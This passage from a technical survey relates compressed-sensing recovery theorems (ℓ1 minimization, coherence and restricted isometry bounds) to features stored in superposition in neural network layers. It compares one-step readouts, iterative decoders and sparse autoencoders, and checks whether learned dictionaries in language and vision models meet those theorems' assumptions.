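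ℓ1 minimization does much worse on codes with mixed signs. The inner products of a dual certificate with the atoms follow a curve with no frequency above 499. Bernstein's inequality limits the slope of such a curve, so it cannot go from 1 to −1 within six points. ℓ1 minimization therefore fails whenever two active atoms at most six points apart have coefficients of opposite sign, which happens for about 95 percent of random codes with 100 active atoms. With a Gaussian dictionary, it recovers nearly all codes of that sparsity.

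Very sparse matrices violate the moment condition instead. If the expected number of nonzero entries per column stays at 3 as m grows, the nonzero entries must grow to keep the variance at 1, so their higher moments are unbounded. In the running example, where each entry would be nonzero with probability 0.003, about 5 percent of the atoms are zero, and a random code with 100 active atoms almost certainly uses one of them.

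Clustered atoms do not always harm recovery. In the 0/1 matrices that Donoho and Tanner tested, two typical atoms have an inner product of about 1/2 after scaling, because both have a large component along the all-ones vector. The coherence bound then guarantees recovery for only one active atom, yet these matrices follow the Gaussian curve. We can explain this by projecting the shared direction out of every atom and the signal. Any code for the original signal is also a code for the projected one, so if ℓ1 minimization recovers a code after the projection, it also recovers it before. The shared direction therefore reduces the effective signal dimension by at most about one.

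### The strong threshold

As noted earlier, random trials cannot test the strong threshold, because they almost never find the rare patterns that fail.

A dictionary of 1,024 spikes and the 1,024 columns of a Walsh matrix, scaled to unit length, shows how much those patterns can matter. It belongs to a family that meets the conditions of Dudeja and colleagues once the columns have random signs. A Gaussian dictionary of this size has a weak threshold of about 394 active atoms and a strong threshold of about 91. In the spike and Walsh dictionary, uniqueness already fails at 32 active atoms, as it does for spikes and sinusoids. Here the ten-bit labels of the 32 active spikes form a subspace instead of a comb. Shifted subspaces also work, with some signs changed. Subspaces and their shifts make up about 3.5 billion of the 5 × 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 32 spikes, so random trials would essentially never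 find one.

The gap can widen with matrix size, as it does for Steiner equiangular tight frames. Real-valued families with n/m near 2 meet the same conditions, but their spark grows only like √m, while the Gaussian strong threshold grows in proportion to m.

The theorems above leave the strong threshold open for matrices with independent entries. Oymak and Tropp bound the failure probability for one code by a constant times n^(1−p/4), which is too large for a union bound over exponentially many patterns. Bayati and colleagues count most faces rather than all of them. They cite a proof by Adamczak and colleagues that, for a class of matrices with independent columns and fixed m/n, ℓ1 minimization recovers every code up to a sparsity proportional to n. That proof does not show that the constant of proportionality matches the Gaussian one.

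## Recovery theorems for features in superposition

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often treat a layer's activations as sparse codes. In this model, a layer with m neurons stores n features of its input, such as whether a text is in French, along n directions. The activation vector is

h = Dx = x₁d₁ + … + x_n d_n,

where x_i is the value of feature i and the atom d_i is its feature direction. When n exceeds m, the directions overlap and the features are in superposition. Elhage and colleagues introduced this model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress sparse random features into h and then estimate them as

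x̂ = ReLU(Dᵀh + b),

where b is a vector of biases and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is a one-step readout, which the next layer of a network can compute directly. ℓ1 minimization, by contrast, solves an optimization problem for each activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that the one-step readout is therefore less powerful than the algorithms of compressed sensing, the field that studies sparse recovery from few measurements.

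### Unique codes that one step cannot read

Even if h determines x uniquely, a one-step readout may fail to find x. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call the assumption h = Dx "linear representation" and the ability to read each feature with a single inner product "linear accessibility". Earlier work often treated the two as equivalent.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features in one dimension where the sparse code is unique but no linear estimate recovers it. If the atoms are 1 and −1 and the features are nonnegative, then h = x₁ − x₂. When at most one feature is active, the sign of h shows which one, so the code is unique, and ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both values. The best linear estimate of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rarely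 the two are active together.

No linear readout can return all values exactly when n exceeds m. Suppose it estimates feature i as ⟨b_i, h⟩, where the probe vector b_i has inner product 1 with d_i. The inner products ⟨b_i, d_j⟩ for i ≠ j measure interference, the amount by which feature j disturbs the estimate of feature i. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the mean square of these numbers is at least

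(n − m)/(m(n − 1)),

the square of the Welch bound. The proof is similar to that of the Welch bound. The n by n matrix of all the inner products has rank at most m and trace n, so its squared entries again add up to at least n²/m.

In the running example of 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the root-mean-square interference is at least 0.03. If k randomly chosen features equal 1, the typical error in an estimate is at least about 0.03√k, or 0.13 for k = 20. But Borobia and colleagues note that a threshold can identify the active features without error, because it only has to separate estimates near 1 from estimates near 0.

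### Random features in a fixed dictionary

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove when the one-step readout finds the support. In their random model, each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For atoms of unit length they choose the bias

b_i = −1/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} ⟨d_i, d_j⟩.

The sum cancels the average interference, and the −1/2 places the threshold halfway between an inactive and an active feature. The input to the ReLU for feature i is then

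(x_i − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨d_i, d_j⟩(x_j − p).

The first part is 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one. The readout therefore finds the exact support if the remaining sum is below 1/2 in absolute value for every i.

The terms of that sum are independent, have mean zero and are at most μ in absolute value. Their variances add up to at most p Σ_j ⟨d_i, d_j⟩², which is at most p‖D‖². Bernstein's inequality, a tail bound for sums of bounded independent variables, gives

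P(|sum| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−(t²/2)/(p‖D‖² + μt/3)).

Setting t = 1/2 and adding up the failure probabilities of all n features shows that the readout finds the support with probability at least 1 − ε if

p‖D‖² ≤ 1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6.

For a tight frame, ‖D‖² = n/m. The expected number of active features is k = pn, so the condition becomes

k ≤ m[1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6].

If μ is at most a small constant divided by log n, this allows k of order m/log n, the same order as in the earlier theorems on random supports. Those theorems needed random signs or low average coherence to keep interference from accumulating, whereas here the bias removes its systematic part.

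If the atoms also sum to zero, every bias equals −1/2 + p. This agrees with experiments on trained toy models, where the learned biases are all close to the same negative number.

For the running example, take ε = 0.1. Then log(200,000) is 12.2, and the first term in the brackets is 0.0102. Even with μ at the Welch floor of 0.03, the second term is 0.0050, so the theorem allows an expected

1,000 × (0.0102 − 0.0050) ≈ 5.2

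active features. The condition fails for every k once μ exceeds 0.061, so a Gaussian dictionary with μ = 0.18 gets no guarantee.

The theorem also bounds the errors when 2x̂ is used to estimate the values, but only for even sparser codes. At the Welch floor, when the expected number of active features is one, it can guarantee only that the errors are at most 0.64.

### A fixed support and random directions

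*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) randomizes the dictionary instead of the features, drawing the atoms independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. The support and coefficients may follow any pattern that does not depend on the dictionary, as long as no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value. The guarantee is non-uniform.

Fix one atom d_i. Its inner product U with another random atom satisfies E[exp(λU)] ≤ exp(λ²/(2m)) for every λ. Multiplying these bounds over at most k interfering features and applying Markov's inequality shows that the total interference reaches t with probability at most

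2exp(−mt²/(2k)).

A union bound over all n features then keeps every error below t, with failure probability at most δ, if

k ≤ mt²/(2 log(2n/δ)).

With t = 1/2, this is m/(8 log(2n/δ)), which is the formula of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for a tight frame without the coherence term. In the running example with δ = 0.1, it gives 250/24.4 ≈ 10.2, so up to 10 features can be active. Vompa also allows for noise in the activations by reserving part of the permitted error for it. The tolerable noise per coordinate shrinks like 1/√(log n).

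To see how loose the bound is, Vompa ran 40,000 trials at each of many settings, with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 atoms and 64 to 512 dimensions. When failures were rare, the measured failure rates were close to an estimate that treats the interference as Gaussian with variance k/m.

In the running example, the Gaussian estimate gives a more than 90 percent chance of finding the exact support for up to 13 active features. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 extends this to 19, because there are far more inactive features that could cross the threshold by accident than active ones that could fall below it. With the best threshold, near 0.65, the readout succeeds on half of all codes at about 26 active features. The theorems therefore understate what one step can do, but only by a small factor. ℓ1 minimization reaches the same 50 percent success rate at 189 active features.

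### Every support at once

For a guarantee that covers all supports of up to k features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test, again for features that equal 0 or 1. Consider the inner product of d_i with the activation vector:

- If feature i is inactive, the largest possible value is P_i, the sum of the k largest positive inner products between d_i and other atoms.
- If feature i is active, the smallest possible value is 1 − N_i, where N_i is the sum of the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative inner products.

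Some bias separates the two cases if and only if P_i < 1 − N_i. The readout therefore finds every support exactly when

P_i + N_i < 1 for every i.

If an atom has too few inner products of one sign, the sum includes all of them. Unlike restricted isometry, this condition is easy to check by sorting each row of the Gram matrix.

In an equiangular tight frame every inner product is μ or −μ. If some atom has at least k positive and k − 1 negative ones, the condition is (2k − 1)μ < 1, or

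k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This is the familiar coherence bound, but here it is the exact limit of the readout. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that it holds for every real equiangular tight frame with n > m + 1. The hard part is showing that the signs are balanced enough, and for this they use the link between these frames and strongly regular graphs to show that at most one atom can have a large majority of one sign.

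In the Paley frame for the prime 1,009, a code can be unique even when the one-step readout fails to find its support. The frame has 1,010 atoms in 505 dimensions and μ = 1/√1,009 ≈ 0.031. Because it is full spark, every code with up to 252 active atoms is unique, but the one-step readout finds every support only up to size 16.

When n = m + 1, all the inner products between distinct atoms can be negative, so active features only lower the pre-ReLU values of inactive ones. The three color atoms are an example. With zero bias, red alone gives (1, −1/2, −1/2) before the ReLU, and red with green gives (1/2, 1/2, −1). Both have the right support after the ReLU. The readout recovers the support for any two active colors, although the coherence bound guarantees recovery for only one.

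For Gaussian dictionaries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues work with a simpler quantity k′, the largest k for which every k by k Gram matrix is strictly diagonally dominant. The true limit lies between about k′/2 and k′. With probability at least 90 percent,

½√(m/log(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5m),

apart from rounding. In the running example this puts k′ between 3 and 107, which guarantees only one active feature.

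The exact test does better. For k = 4, it uses sums of seven inner products. There are about 7 × 10²⁹ ways to choose an atom and seven others, and by the tail bound above, each sum reaches 1 with probability at most e^(−71.4). So with probability above 93 percent, all the sums stay below 1 and the readout finds every support of up to 4 features. For k = 5, the test fails because P_i + N_i averages about 1.01 over the atoms.

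### Why better probes do not remove the square

The readouts so far use the atoms themselves as probes. Garg and colleagues allow any dictionary and any probe vectors, and ask how many dimensions are necessary for all n estimates to be within ε of the truth for every k-sparse code with coefficients between −1 and 1. For fixed ε, they prove that order

k² log n

dimensions suffice, and that at least order

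(k²/log k) log(n/k)

are necessary.

The upper bound uses a random dictionary with coherence below ε/k, so the total interference from k features is less than ε. With ε = 1/2 and a failure probability of 0.1, the construction needs about 166k² dimensions for 10,000 features, so 1,000 dimensions allow two active features.

The lower bound uses the matrix of inner products between probes and atoms, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with such a diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

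Turán's theorem limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group. Here it implies that some probe must have strong interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and activating them together moves the probe's estimate by more than ε while its own feature is inactive.

Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not change the order of the lower bound when features equal 0 or 1 and k < √n. The bound on numerical error holds only for smaller k, up to 7 with 10,000 features and ε = 1/2. Its constant is also unspecified, so the bound mainly describes how the required width grows.

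When probes can differ from atoms, accurate linear readout does not imply that feature directions are nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal atoms, then add a large multiple of one vector to every atom and a large multiple of another, nearly orthogonal vector to every probe. The atoms now point in almost the same direction, as do the probes, but the interference stays small. If the atoms and probes must all have length close to 1 and the errors must be small, the atoms must be nearly orthogonal.

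### Width and the choice of decoder

ℓ1 minimization can recover every k-sparse code from order k log(n/k) dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) compares this growth rate with that of a linear readout for a million features with 100 active at once. With all constants set to 1, the rates give about 920 dimensions for ℓ1 minimization and 20,000 for a linear readout. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

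The constants matter in this comparison. In a Gaussian dictionary, the statistical dimension gives an ℓ1 threshold of about 1,300 dimensions for nearly all codes. Vompa's bound for a single code fixed in advance grows only linearly in k, but with a 10 percent chance of failure it requires 8 × 100 × log(2 × 10⁷) ≈ 13,400 dimensions. At this size, a one-step readout may need far more than 4,096 dimensions even without the quadratic scaling needed to cover every code.

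Shi and colleagues organize recovery results by the class of decoder: linear maps, linear maps followed by a simple nonlinearity, sparse optimization, and arbitrary functions. Recovery by arbitrary functions is limited only by whether the sparse code is unique. They stress that results for different classes often assume different features and error measures, so bounds that appear to conflict may be compatible. The table compares three kinds of decoder on the running example with a Gaussian dictionary. The one-step rows assume that active features equal 1, while the others allow any coefficients.

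| Decoder | One code fixed in advance | Every code at once |
|---|---|---|
| One-step readout, guaranteed | 10 | 4 |
| One-step readout, estimated limit | about 26 | 4 |
| ℓ1 minimization, computed threshold | 189 | 49 |
| Any decoder, in exact arithmetic | 999 | 500 |

### New combinations of features

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts one feature from the activation vector. It can work perfectly on combinations of features it was trained on and fail on new ones. Suppose the training data contain red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue. The probe (1, 1/√3) has inner products 1, 0 and −1 with the red, green and blue atoms. With a threshold of 1/2, it detects strong red without error on the training data. When red and blue are both fully active, its output is 1 − 1 = 0, so it misses the red. The activation vector still determines the colors, because a nonnegative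 code with at most two active colors is unique.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features. The task was to predict whether the first feature exceeded 1/2, including for combinations of features withheld during training. They mainly used FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the Lasso separately for each activation vector. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97 percent accuracy on the withheld combinations at every size. Across a range of settings, recovery began to work at about m = 2k log(n/k).

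Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary together with an encoder that estimates the coefficients in one step. In tests, their codes gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. More training data did not close the gap.

The autoencoder's poor recovery came mainly from its learned dictionary, not its one-step encoder. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updating the dictionary did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for the linear probe. With 5,000 features, it also failed to learn the dictionary, and its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true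 ones.

### What iteration changes

An iterative decoder starts from a rough estimate x̂ and computes the unexplained part of the activation vector, h − Dx̂. It then uses the inner products of the atoms with this remainder to correct the estimate. Once the estimate accounts for most of the active features, the remainder contains much less interference, so weaker features are easier to detect than in a one-step readout, where the full interference is present.

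Sparse autoencoders can include such corrections, so that the dictionary and the iterative encoder train together. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced a version based on matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution from the residual. Vompa compared it with a new version that corrects all coefficients at each step and keeps only the largest. On synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, iteration improved recovery of the support.

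On real models, the benefit depended on the algorithm. Vompa replaced a layer's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The rise in loss measures reconstruction quality rather than feature recovery, since the true features are unknown.

| Encoder | Increase in loss, CLIP image model | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B language model |
|---|---|---|
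| One step | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Joint correction, 8 iterations | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| Joint correction, 16 iterations | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 iterations | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both methods helped on the image model, but repeated joint correction made the language model's loss worse. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large coefficients in the language model. Matching pursuit can subtract these before they distort the estimates of smaller features.

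## Whether learned feature directions meet the assumptions

The typical-case theorems collectively assume spread-out directions, a flat spectrum, independent supports, generic coefficients, small residual error and a known dictionary. For neural networks, most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. On average, the atoms in these dictionaries overlap only slightly more than random ones. But some dictionaries contain nearly identical atoms, features do not fire independently, reconstruction errors are large, and two training runs on the same activations can produce different atoms.

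### Spread-out directions

In their study of matching-pursuit autoencoders, Costa, Fel and colleagues trained several types of autoencoder on four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer) with 25 atoms per dimension, and plotted the inner products between all pairs of atoms. For standard autoencoders, the histogram has a sharp peak at zero, so most pairs are nearly orthogonal. For matching-pursuit autoencoders, the histogram is much broader, and many pairs clearly overlap. The matching-pursuit encoder corrects for the atoms it has already chosen, so its dictionary can contain overlapping atoms that are rarely active together.

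A Gaussian dictionary would also give a histogram with a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of 1/√m. But the histogram shows little about the worst pair, because a thousand nearly identical pairs would be invisible among fifty million.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the worst pair of atoms in dictionaries for two language models. The dictionaries have 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions for Pythia 70M, and 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions for Llama 3.1 8B. They used two types of autoencoder, TopK and their own adaptive elastic net. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The adaptive elastic net penalizes squared coefficients and adjusts the ℓ1 penalty for each atom.

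| Model and autoencoder | Active atoms | Coherence | Atoms that never fire | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, TopK | 32 | 0.989 | 14% | 0.76 |
| Pythia 70M, elastic net | 34 | 0.963 | 1% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 32 | 1.000 | 88% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, elastic net | 35 | 0.585 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 128 | 1.000 | 80% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, elastic net | 126 | 0.989 | 39% | 0.47 |

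Gaussian dictionaries of these sizes would have coherences of about 0.24 and 0.10, by Cai and Jiang's limit law. At a coherence of 0.99, the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. The one dictionary in the table with much lower coherence explains only a fifth of the variance. Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK autoencoders without the auxiliary loss that usually revives unused atoms, so standard training may do better.

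### Leverage and the spectrum

The theorems on random supports also need a small spectral norm ‖D‖, which rules out many atoms crowding into a few directions. Borobia and colleagues measured a related quantity, the leverage of each atom:

h_i = d_iᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i.

The leverage h_i determines how well a linear probe can read feature i. If a probe b satisfies ⟨b, d_i⟩ = 1, its squared inner products with the other atoms add up to bᵀDDᵀb − 1. The best probe, (DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i/h_i, reduces this total to 1/h_i − 1, so atoms with lower leverage have more interference.

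The leverages always add up to m, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of 1/h_i is at least n²/m, with equality only if every leverage is m/n. The ratio of a dictionary's mean-square interference under the best probes to the lowest possible value for its size is

R = m/(n(n − m)) · (Σ 1/h_i − n).

Borobia and colleagues computed R for 40 published matrices from five model families, with 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 atoms per dimension. Twenty-four are autoencoder dictionaries and 16 are weight matrices from a language model. All 40 have a higher R than a Gaussian matrix of the same shape.

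| Matrices | R |
|---|---|
| Gaussian controls | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized SmolLM2-135M | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| Published matrices from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

The second row compares pairs of autoencoders that EleutherAI, a research group, trained with the same recipe on a small language model and on a copy with random weights. The trained model gave the higher R at all ten layers tested, so the training recipe alone does not produce most of the excess. This suggests that the learned geometry reflects something in the model, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

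The excess is small, since even at R = 1.2018 the root-mean-square interference is only about 10 percent above the minimum. But some atoms are weak, which the average doesn't show. Borobia and colleagues also computed a number of active features at which, for some feature, every linear probe with a threshold must fail on at least one combination of active features. This number is 13 to 45 for the published matrices, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for Gaussian matrices of the same shape.

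R can be near 1 even when the spectrum is not flat. Multiplying D by any invertible m by m matrix leaves every leverage unchanged, even if the matrix stretches some directions far more than others. In the earlier example where 10,000 atoms share a vector u, the spectral norm is very large but R is close to 1. R also does not detect copies. As Borobia and colleagues point out, a dictionary made of several copies of one orthonormal basis has R = 1 exactly, and no decoder can determine which copy is active.

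### The same sizes with different atoms

If learned dictionaries followed the Gaussian phase transition, the success of ℓ1 minimization on typical codes would depend only on m/n and k/m. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained different kinds of dictionaries with both ratios fixed. In an expander autoencoder, each atom has only q nonzero entries, whose positions are random and stay fixed while training adjusts their values. All the dictionaries below have n = 8m and 64 active atoms.

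| Language model and layer | m | k/m | Relative error, sparse atoms | Relative error, dense atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 512 | 0.125 | 0.541 (q = 7) | 0.342 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 768 | 0.083 | 0.520 (q = 10) | 0.332 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.764 (q = 7) | 0.489 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.757 (q = 7) | 0.499 |

The relative error is the length of the unexplained part of an activation vector divided by the length of the whole vector. It depends strongly on the atoms even when m, n and k stay the same. In another comparison on Pythia-70M, with q = 200, Mendoza-Smith restricted the nonzero entries to a few fixed blocks of coordinates. The error rose from 0.415 to 0.518, and the share of unused atoms rose from 0.7 to 6.2 percent.

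These results do not contradict universality. Reconstruction error measures how well a dictionary fits the activations, whereas the phase transition concerns signals that have an exact sparse code in the dictionary. A dictionary's fit therefore does not determine whether its codes are unique.

Mendoza-Smith also proved a uniqueness theorem for these dictionaries. It assumes that any 2k atoms together use at least a fraction 1 − ε of the 2kq coordinates they would use if none overlapped. Every k-sparse code is unique if 2β²ε < 1, where β is at least 1 and grows when an atom concentrates its length in a few entries. The trained Pythia-70M dictionaries never met this condition at the sizes tested. They could not have met it for q = 50 and k = 64, because 128 atoms have 6,400 nonzero entries but there are only 512 coordinates, so ε is at least 0.92.

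### Which features fire together

The simplest random-support model makes every set of k atoms equally likely, but learned codes depart from this in several ways. In the TopK dictionary for Pythia 70M with 128 active atoms, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the most active tenth of the atoms accounts for 86 percent of the total activation. If firing counts divide the same way, an atom in that tenth fires, on average, 8.6 times as often as the average atom in the dictionary. Two such atoms would then fire together about 74 times as often as two average ones, even if they fire independently.

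Hierarchies create stronger dependence because, for example, a feature for a breed of dog should fire only when the feature for dogs does. Overlapping atoms may also fire together more often than a random model predicts. Costa, Fel and colleagues compared autoencoders using the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one atom and r others. Standard autoencoders had lower values than matching-pursuit autoencoders over the full dictionary, which makes their dictionaries look more orthogonal, but higher values among atoms active on the same input. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories.

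To see how much dependence can matter, suppose that 10,000 atoms include 1,000 near-duplicate pairs and that each atom is active in 1 percent of codes, so the average support has 100 atoms.

| How the two atoms in a pair fire | Expected number of complete pairs in a support |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 |
| Together 10 percent of the time | 1 |
| Always together | 10 |
| Never together | 0 |

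In the second row, one atom is active in 10 percent of the codes that use the other. About nine in ten supports avoid the problem if features fire independently, but almost every support contains several complete pairs if paired features always fire together. The dictionary and each atom's firing rate are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell the cases apart.

A code that uses both atoms of a nearly parallel pair is fragile. If the atoms have an inner product of 0.99, moving one unit of coefficient from one to the other changes the signal by only √0.02 ≈ 0.14. The code is still unique in exact arithmetic if the dictionary is full spark, but a small error can make it hard to tell which atom has which coefficient. But if the two coefficients are always equal, a single atom can replace the pair with little loss.

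Decoding can also fail in the last row. Each support is well conditioned, but a decoder still has to determine which member of a pair is active, and whether it can depends on the union of two possible supports. On average, two independently drawn supports have 0.2 pairs split between them, with one member in each support.

### Coefficients and residual error

Many theorems on random supports also assume random signs. In Mendoza-Smith's tests on Pythia-70M, no atom in any trained autoencoder fired with a negative coefficient. Results that assume random signs therefore do not apply directly to these codes, and the theory of nonnegative codes or of average coherence fits them better.

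For the full-spark theorem, coefficients are generic if they come from a probability density. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that autoencoder codes usually satisfy a condition of this kind. Among inputs with the same support, a one-step encoder is a linear map plus a constant. If the activations spread smoothly over a surface of at least k dimensions, and the encoder does not reduce it to fewer than k, the k coefficients have a density. The argument fails if k atoms describe fewer than k degrees of freedom. For example, if a model places the days of the week on a circle, two atoms can describe the circle's plane, but their coefficients lie on a curve, which has no area, so they have no density. The curve may still avoid the exceptional codes, but a theorem that holds for almost every choice of coefficients does not guarantee it.

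The assumption of small residual error has much weaker support. In the comparison at fixed sizes, dense dictionaries left relative errors of 0.33 to 0.50. A better search for the code removes only part of the error. On Pythia-70M, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit lowered the error from 0.343 to 0.270.

Errors this large make the stability bounds almost useless. For δ_2k = 1/2 and an error of 0.342, the earlier bound allows two codes that fit equally well to differ by as much as 0.97 times the signal's length. Completely unrelated codes are still unlikely to fit. In a Gaussian dictionary with 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, the expected number of 64-atom supports that come this close to a signal in a random direction is below 10⁻²⁵. A second code that fits is more likely to keep the large coefficients and exchange some of the small ones.

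### Approximate restricted isometry

Nelson and colleagues propose a condition that considers only supports that occur. Draw two codes independently from the distribution of codes, and let S be the union of their supports. A dictionary satisfies approximate restricted isometry at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v supported on S, with probability one over the draw of S.

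If δ is below 1, each signal has at most one code whose support occurs under the distribution, by the same argument as for ordinary restricted isometry. The signal may still have other codes on supports that never occur.

The supports determine how much weaker this condition is than ordinary restricted isometry. If every set of k atoms has positive probability, however small, the unions of two such sets include every set of 2k atoms, and the condition is the same as δ_2k ≤ δ. It is easier to satisfy only when some sets of k atoms never occur.

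**The regularizer.** Let G_S be the Gram matrix of the atoms in S, with eigenvalues λ_i. Because the atoms have unit length, the eigenvalues average 1, and their mean squared deviation from 1 is

(1/|S|) Σ (λ_i − 1)² = tr(G_S²)/|S| − 1.

For a vector g of independent standard Gaussians, the expected value of ‖G_S g‖² is tr(G_S²), so a single random vector gives an estimate that takes little compute. Nelson and colleagues add this estimate to the training loss with weight 0.1. They let S contain the 2k atoms with the largest coefficients before the encoder sets any to zero, rather than considering every pair of inputs. These atoms are the most likely to be alternatives to one another for encoding the same input.

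For random atoms, the penalty is about (2k − 1)/m. With m = 768 and k = 40, the sizes used in the experiments, this is 79/768 ≈ 0.103. A low penalty does not guarantee that δ is below 1, because the penalty is an average and a single bad direction may barely change it. If two atoms in S are identical, an eigenvalue is zero and uniqueness fails, but their overlap adds only 2/80 = 0.025 to the penalty.

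**The theorem.** Take two autoencoders trained on the same distribution. Suppose both satisfy the condition at level δ and reconstruct almost every input with error at most ε. After reordering the atoms and flipping some signs, their dictionaries and codes agree up to errors that tend to zero as ε does, with δ, k and the distribution fixed. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the codes:

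- **Richness:** two independent supports can have any given atom as their only common member. For any two atoms, there are also disjoint supports that contain one each.
- **Diversity:** the coefficients on each observed support have a probability density over some region of positive volume.

Richness requires every pair of atoms to appear in some union S, so the inner product of two atoms cannot exceed δ in absolute value. A dictionary with coherence 0.99, like the TopK dictionaries of Chaudhry and colleagues, could satisfy the hypotheses only with δ of at least 0.99. The theorem therefore does not allow near-duplicate atoms, even if they never fire together.

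After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalized the main arguments in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra and found that the original diversity assumption was too weak. The assumption required k sufficiently varied codes for each support, but the proof also needs those codes to share a support in the second autoencoder. They fixed the problem by assuming a density.

Nelson and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active atoms, on activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2. They tested three changes to TopK, one after another. The first, signed TopK, allows negative coefficients, so the dictionary no longer needs separate atoms for a direction and its opposite. The second adds the penalty, and the third replaces the one-step encoder with five correction steps. The researchers then matched the atoms of autoencoders trained from different random seeds.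 In the table, support overlap is the number of active atoms two autoencoders share on an input, divided by the number active in either.

| Model and autoencoder | Squared error | Penalty | Support overlap | Overlap using matching pursuit | Cosine of matched atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M, signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
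| Pythia-160M, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M, with penalty and five steps | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2, signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2, with penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2, with penalty and five steps | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

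Without the penalty, atoms that compete for the same input have an average squared overlap less than twice that of random atoms, which is fairly favorable to the assumption that directions are spread out. The evidence that better conditioning makes codes more stable is mixed. On Pythia-160M, the largest gain in overlap came from allowing negative coefficients, which left the penalty term unchanged. Adding the penalty then helped when the codes came from orthogonal matching pursuit but hurt when they came from the encoder. On DINOv2, it helped in both cases.

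The remaining disagreement is large. An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of 40 atoms are shared, and a cosine of 0.813 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. The squared errors, measured on activations of unit length, are also much larger than the ε that the theorem requires.

### The dictionary is an estimate

A learned dictionary is an estimate of the network's feature directions, and the training method influences its geometry, so checking the dictionary tests those directions only indirectly. Costa, Fel and colleagues attribute the near-orthogonality of standard autoencoders' dictionaries to the encoder, which selects all the atoms at once and so works better when they do not interfere. On the same image models, the matching-pursuit encoder gave a dictionary with many more overlaps, so the method must have partly shaped at least one of the two geometries.

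The penalty of Nelson and colleagues shows the same problem more directly. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the measured value from 0.183 to 0.114 but barely changed the squared error (0.177 to 0.179), so the activations do not determine which value is right. On synthetic data from a dictionary with clustered atoms, the penalty lowered the value from 0.229 to 0.095, below the value for random atoms, while the squared error stayed near 0.3. With the five-step encoder and the same penalty, the error fell to 0.040 and the value returned to 0.230, so the low value was probably a sign of a poor fit.

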